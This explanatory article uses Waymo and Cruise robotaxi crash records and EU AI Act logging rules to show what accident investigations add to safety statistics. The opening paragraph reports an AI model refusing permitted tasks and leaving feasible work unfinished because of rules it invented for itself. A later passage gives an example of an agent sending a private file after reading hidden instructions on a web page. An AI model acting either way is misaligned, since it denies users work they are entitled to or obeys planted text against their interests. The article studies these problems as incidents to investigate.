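The admission came as Anthropic denied a new accusation that it had trained Claude to sabotage users' work. Its representative Edwin Arbus attributed unfinished tasks to excessive caution. He said that during long sessions, Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. He added that models without the latest training changes also behave this way. The changes therefore aren't necessary for the behaviour, but they could have made it more common. In repeated programming tests, the new model Mythos 5.2 left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of sessions, compared with 4% for the earlier Fable 5.1. Arbus asked affected users to send their session identifiers so that the company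 could investigate their cases.

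## What do accident investigations add to safety statistics?

Self-driving cars in the United States have a fuller public record than language-model services do. Their operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate defects. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), looks for the causes of selected accidents and recommends changes. Anyone can therefore compare a fleet's average crash rate with detailed accounts of its failures.

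### How many miles without a death?

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, if a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n* deaths per mile. That limit equals the human rate when *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars' safety by test driving alone before releasing them.

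By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death would have to drive much farther, about 435 million miles, to show that it is no worse than human drivers, and a fleet with two would need about 578 million.

By June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's distance. Reaching that distance would not settle how Waymo's fatal-crash rate compares with human drivers', because the 1.09 figure is a national average and Waymo drives mainly on city streets. The calculation also assumes that the risk per mile stays the same, but Waymo has changed its software many times. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

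### Waymo's crash rates

Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common than deaths, so comparing a fleet's rates of them takes fewer miles. Waymo's figures up to June 2026 include every crash of the given type, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
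| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right.

The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, much as importance weighting adjusts old data to match a new mix of customers. They also raised the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit each city, but without the correction Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

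The mileage data also don't allow an adjustment for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver. Because the method pools all the miles, years of good driving could keep the overall crash rate low even after a dangerous new software release.

The benefit is smallest in front-to-rear collisions. Waymo had 88 of these injury crashes, compared with 169 expected from human drivers. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the figures don't show how often the other driver was to blame.

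Waymo has published its data, and peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describe the method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published an independent estimate in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of them in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

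IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own result. Its results for all police-reportable crashes vary more between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also criticised the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so outsiders can't work out the other companies' crash rates.

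### Driving past school buses

In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began stopping for school buses with flashing red lights, then driving on while the lights were still flashing or the bus's stop arm was still out. Children may be crossing the road at that moment, and Texas law requires drivers to remain stopped. None of these crash rates could reveal this mistake.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstacle to the school bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. Neither the features nor the new predictions were dangerous alone, since the bad behaviour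 appeared only when the release combined them.

A summary figure much narrower than the crash rate helped engineers find the fault. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers identified the faulty behaviour while analysing a rise in how often Waymo's cars passed buses with the stop arm out. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason.

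Waymo installed new software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. A week later, NHTSA's Tanya Topka emailed the company to ask about 19 school bus incidents that Austin's school district had documented (Topka, 2025). Waymo formally recalled the earlier software in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions from the fault.

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four more violations after the update. The NTSB has published preliminary findings about the one on 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals.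 The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

In a list of violations, this incident looks like those of the previous autumn. The trace points to a different cause, because the car had stopped and a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Fixing the August fault would not prevent such a mistake. Waymo might need to give its assistants a better view of the scene, or require a second check before a car passes a bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so the assistant's answer may be only part of it.

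On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked and what caused the later incidents. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). This is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires somebody to record the violation.

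### A good average and a repeatable fault

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company's cars are better than human drivers around school buses. He said human drivers in Austin had once committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, compared with about two dozen known violations by Waymo. But Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis. At that earlier rate, human drivers would commit about 5,000 violations in half a year. Two dozen is about 0.5% of that, so over a similar period Waymo would do better than people only if its cars made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that meet a stopped school bus. Peña's statement doesn't include that share.

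Even if his claim is true, the fault was real. It came from a particular release, recurred in similar circumstances and had a fix. Waymo's low crash rate is also real, and the known violations don't affect it because they caused no collisions. If one had injured a child, the company's total of about 180 injury crashes would have risen by only one, and its advantage over human drivers would still have rounded to 82%.

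Crash statistics leave out most of the details of the crashes they include. In January 2026, a Waymo car braked from 17 miles per hour but hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the child, who reported minor injuries, had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two vehicles. In the crash rate, this counts the same as any other minor-injury crash. An investigator can ask whether the car should have been going more slowly beside a queue of parents' cars.

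Some faults also occur in conditions that a statistic does not cover. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. California had already barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several cars drove into active construction zones, and the company then stopped using freeways across the country. No one was hurt, but even injuries would not have shown up in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, because it excludes freeways.

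The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's signal until something briefly blocked its sensors' view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November, but was still working on the fix for closed lanes when it announced the recalls.

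### How a Cruise robotaxi came to drag a pedestrian

The most detailed public investigation of a robotaxi crash concerns Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Cruise driverless car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped against the pedestrian signal into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

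Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their reports into one timeline. The times below are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the woman will cross the robotaxi's lane. The car keeps accelerating. |
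| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider this possibility. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, in view of the robotaxi's camera. |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. The car speeds up slightly. |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph. |
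| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software slow the car to a halt. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop. |

The chain of events began when a learned model predicted that the woman would leave the robotaxi's lane before the car reached her. Because of that prediction, the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in the lane. She did leave the lane, but oncoming traffic then trapped her in front of the Nissan. The robotaxi's software was tracking both her and the Nissan but never checked whether they might collide.

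After the Nissan hit her, the software classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. The car finally braked in response to an unidentified object in the road. Exponent calculated that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact.

The second error came at the impact. The software classified the collision using the last positions it had recorded for nearby objects. The car's own body partly hid the woman from its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so the software had the wrong position for her. It registered a side impact instead of a person under the front wheel.

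This mattered because the software's next action depended on the type of collision. The car was supposed to pull over out of traffic after a collision the software classified as a side impact. The industry calls such a stop a minimal risk condition, but in this case pulling over increased the harm. A third error, about the car's own location, also contributed to the decision to pull over. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

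The car began to move again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote worker could intervene. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. It eventually stopped the car because her body was making a wheel spin, without recognising that anyone was there. If it hadn't, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

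### Which cause to repair

Quinn Emanuel's report states that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan. That is true, but by the same test, the late braking and the decision to pull over were also causes. Koopman argues that a safe robotaxi must cope with other people's bad driving, so blaming the Nissan doesn't help engineers work out what to improve.

Exponent found that the hardware and software worked as built, but nobody had designed them to handle a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Cruise therefore couldn't fix the problem by returning to an earlier release, as a team can when an update breaks something.

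The sequence also shows that engineers don't have to fix the earliest error first. Better tracking might have prevented the impact, but some sensors will always misread unusual collisions. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a car should wait for a remote worker's confirmation before it moves. If the rule applied to every collision, it would have prevented the dragging even though the software misclassified the collision. The rule could still fail because remote workers make mistakes, as Waymo's assistant in Austin did.

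One such investigation can't establish how dangerous Cruise's cars were on average. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles from 2021 to 2024 but had no mileage data, so it couldn't calculate a crash rate. The investigation also can't show how often the software lost track of pedestrians without hitting them. Cruise would have to search its other drives for similar cases.

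### What investigators need on record

Exponent could reconstruct fractions of a second because the car had stored its speed, camera images, predictions and commands. Quinn Emanuel found it harder to establish what people had done, although it reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It couldn't conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, according to its report, attached to Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). The firm could see who had opened Cruise's incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs that showed the dragging.

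A complete record helps investigators only if they receive it. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The staff at those briefings planned to rely on a video to show what happened and didn't mention the dragging aloud. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had failed to disclose what happened.

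AI agents that work on computers leave less evidence for outsiders. The Austin bus had its own cameras, but no outside party records an agent while it reads web pages and sends messages. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out that existing collections of AI incidents rely largely on public information, which omits evidence such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. They divide the possible causes of an incident into three types and propose records that would help investigators tell them apart.

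| Type of cause | Example for an agent | Similar cause in the robotaxi cases |
|---|---|---|
| System: how developers built or trained it | Dangerous material in the training data | The August release that changed Waymo's predictions |
| Context: what it met while working | A web page with hidden instructions | The remote assistant's wrong answer |
| Cognitive: an error in handling the task | Misunderstanding what the user asked for | Registering a side impact when a person was under the car |

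(The robotaxi examples are not from the paper.) One incident can involve several types. Waymo's new predictions were a change to the system, and they led to a cognitive error, the mistaken conclusion that the car was blocking the bus.

The first kind of record they recommend is an activity log of the user's instructions and the agent's reasoning and actions. This could show that an agent sent a private file to a stranger just after reading a web page that contained instructions to do so. The second is documentation of the system, and sometimes access to it, so that investigators can check whether the same version fails again. The third is information about the agent's tools, such as what each one does and is allowed to change, because a faulty payment tool may cause a wrong payment even if the agent's request was correct.

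Ezell and colleagues distinguish what an incident report should contain from what a company should keep and hand over on request. The distinction makes sense because full logs can hold private conversations, which is also why Anthropic restricts its own engineers' access to them. Full logs are still worth keeping, because the TraceElephant tests showed that an agent's decisive step is easier to find with full traces.

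### Logging and reporting under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some of this record-keeping for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Cars come under separate EU vehicle law, so these duties would not apply directly to a robotaxi.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, so developers of other systems have to decide what to log. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short. NHTSA opened its recall query more than 13 months after the first known school-bus violation,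 and a company that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the early records by then.

Article 72 obliges the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Aggregate metrics would meet much of this need. Article 73 is about single events. It requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

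- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The law also sets deadlines, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident.

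| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider may submit an incomplete first report if a full one follows. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. Engineers naturally want to install a repair at once, but this can make the failure impossible to reproduce unless someone has saved the old version.

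Article 73 does not cover near misses. Waymo's known school-bus violations hurt nobody, so similar events in a system covered by the Act would probably not count as serious incidents. A provider would have to notice them through its own monitoring under Article 72.

The rules for uses such as hiring and lending were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were due to apply a year later. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay covers the definition of a high-risk system and the logging duty in Article 12. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different part of the Act, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they should have little practical effect until the definition applies.
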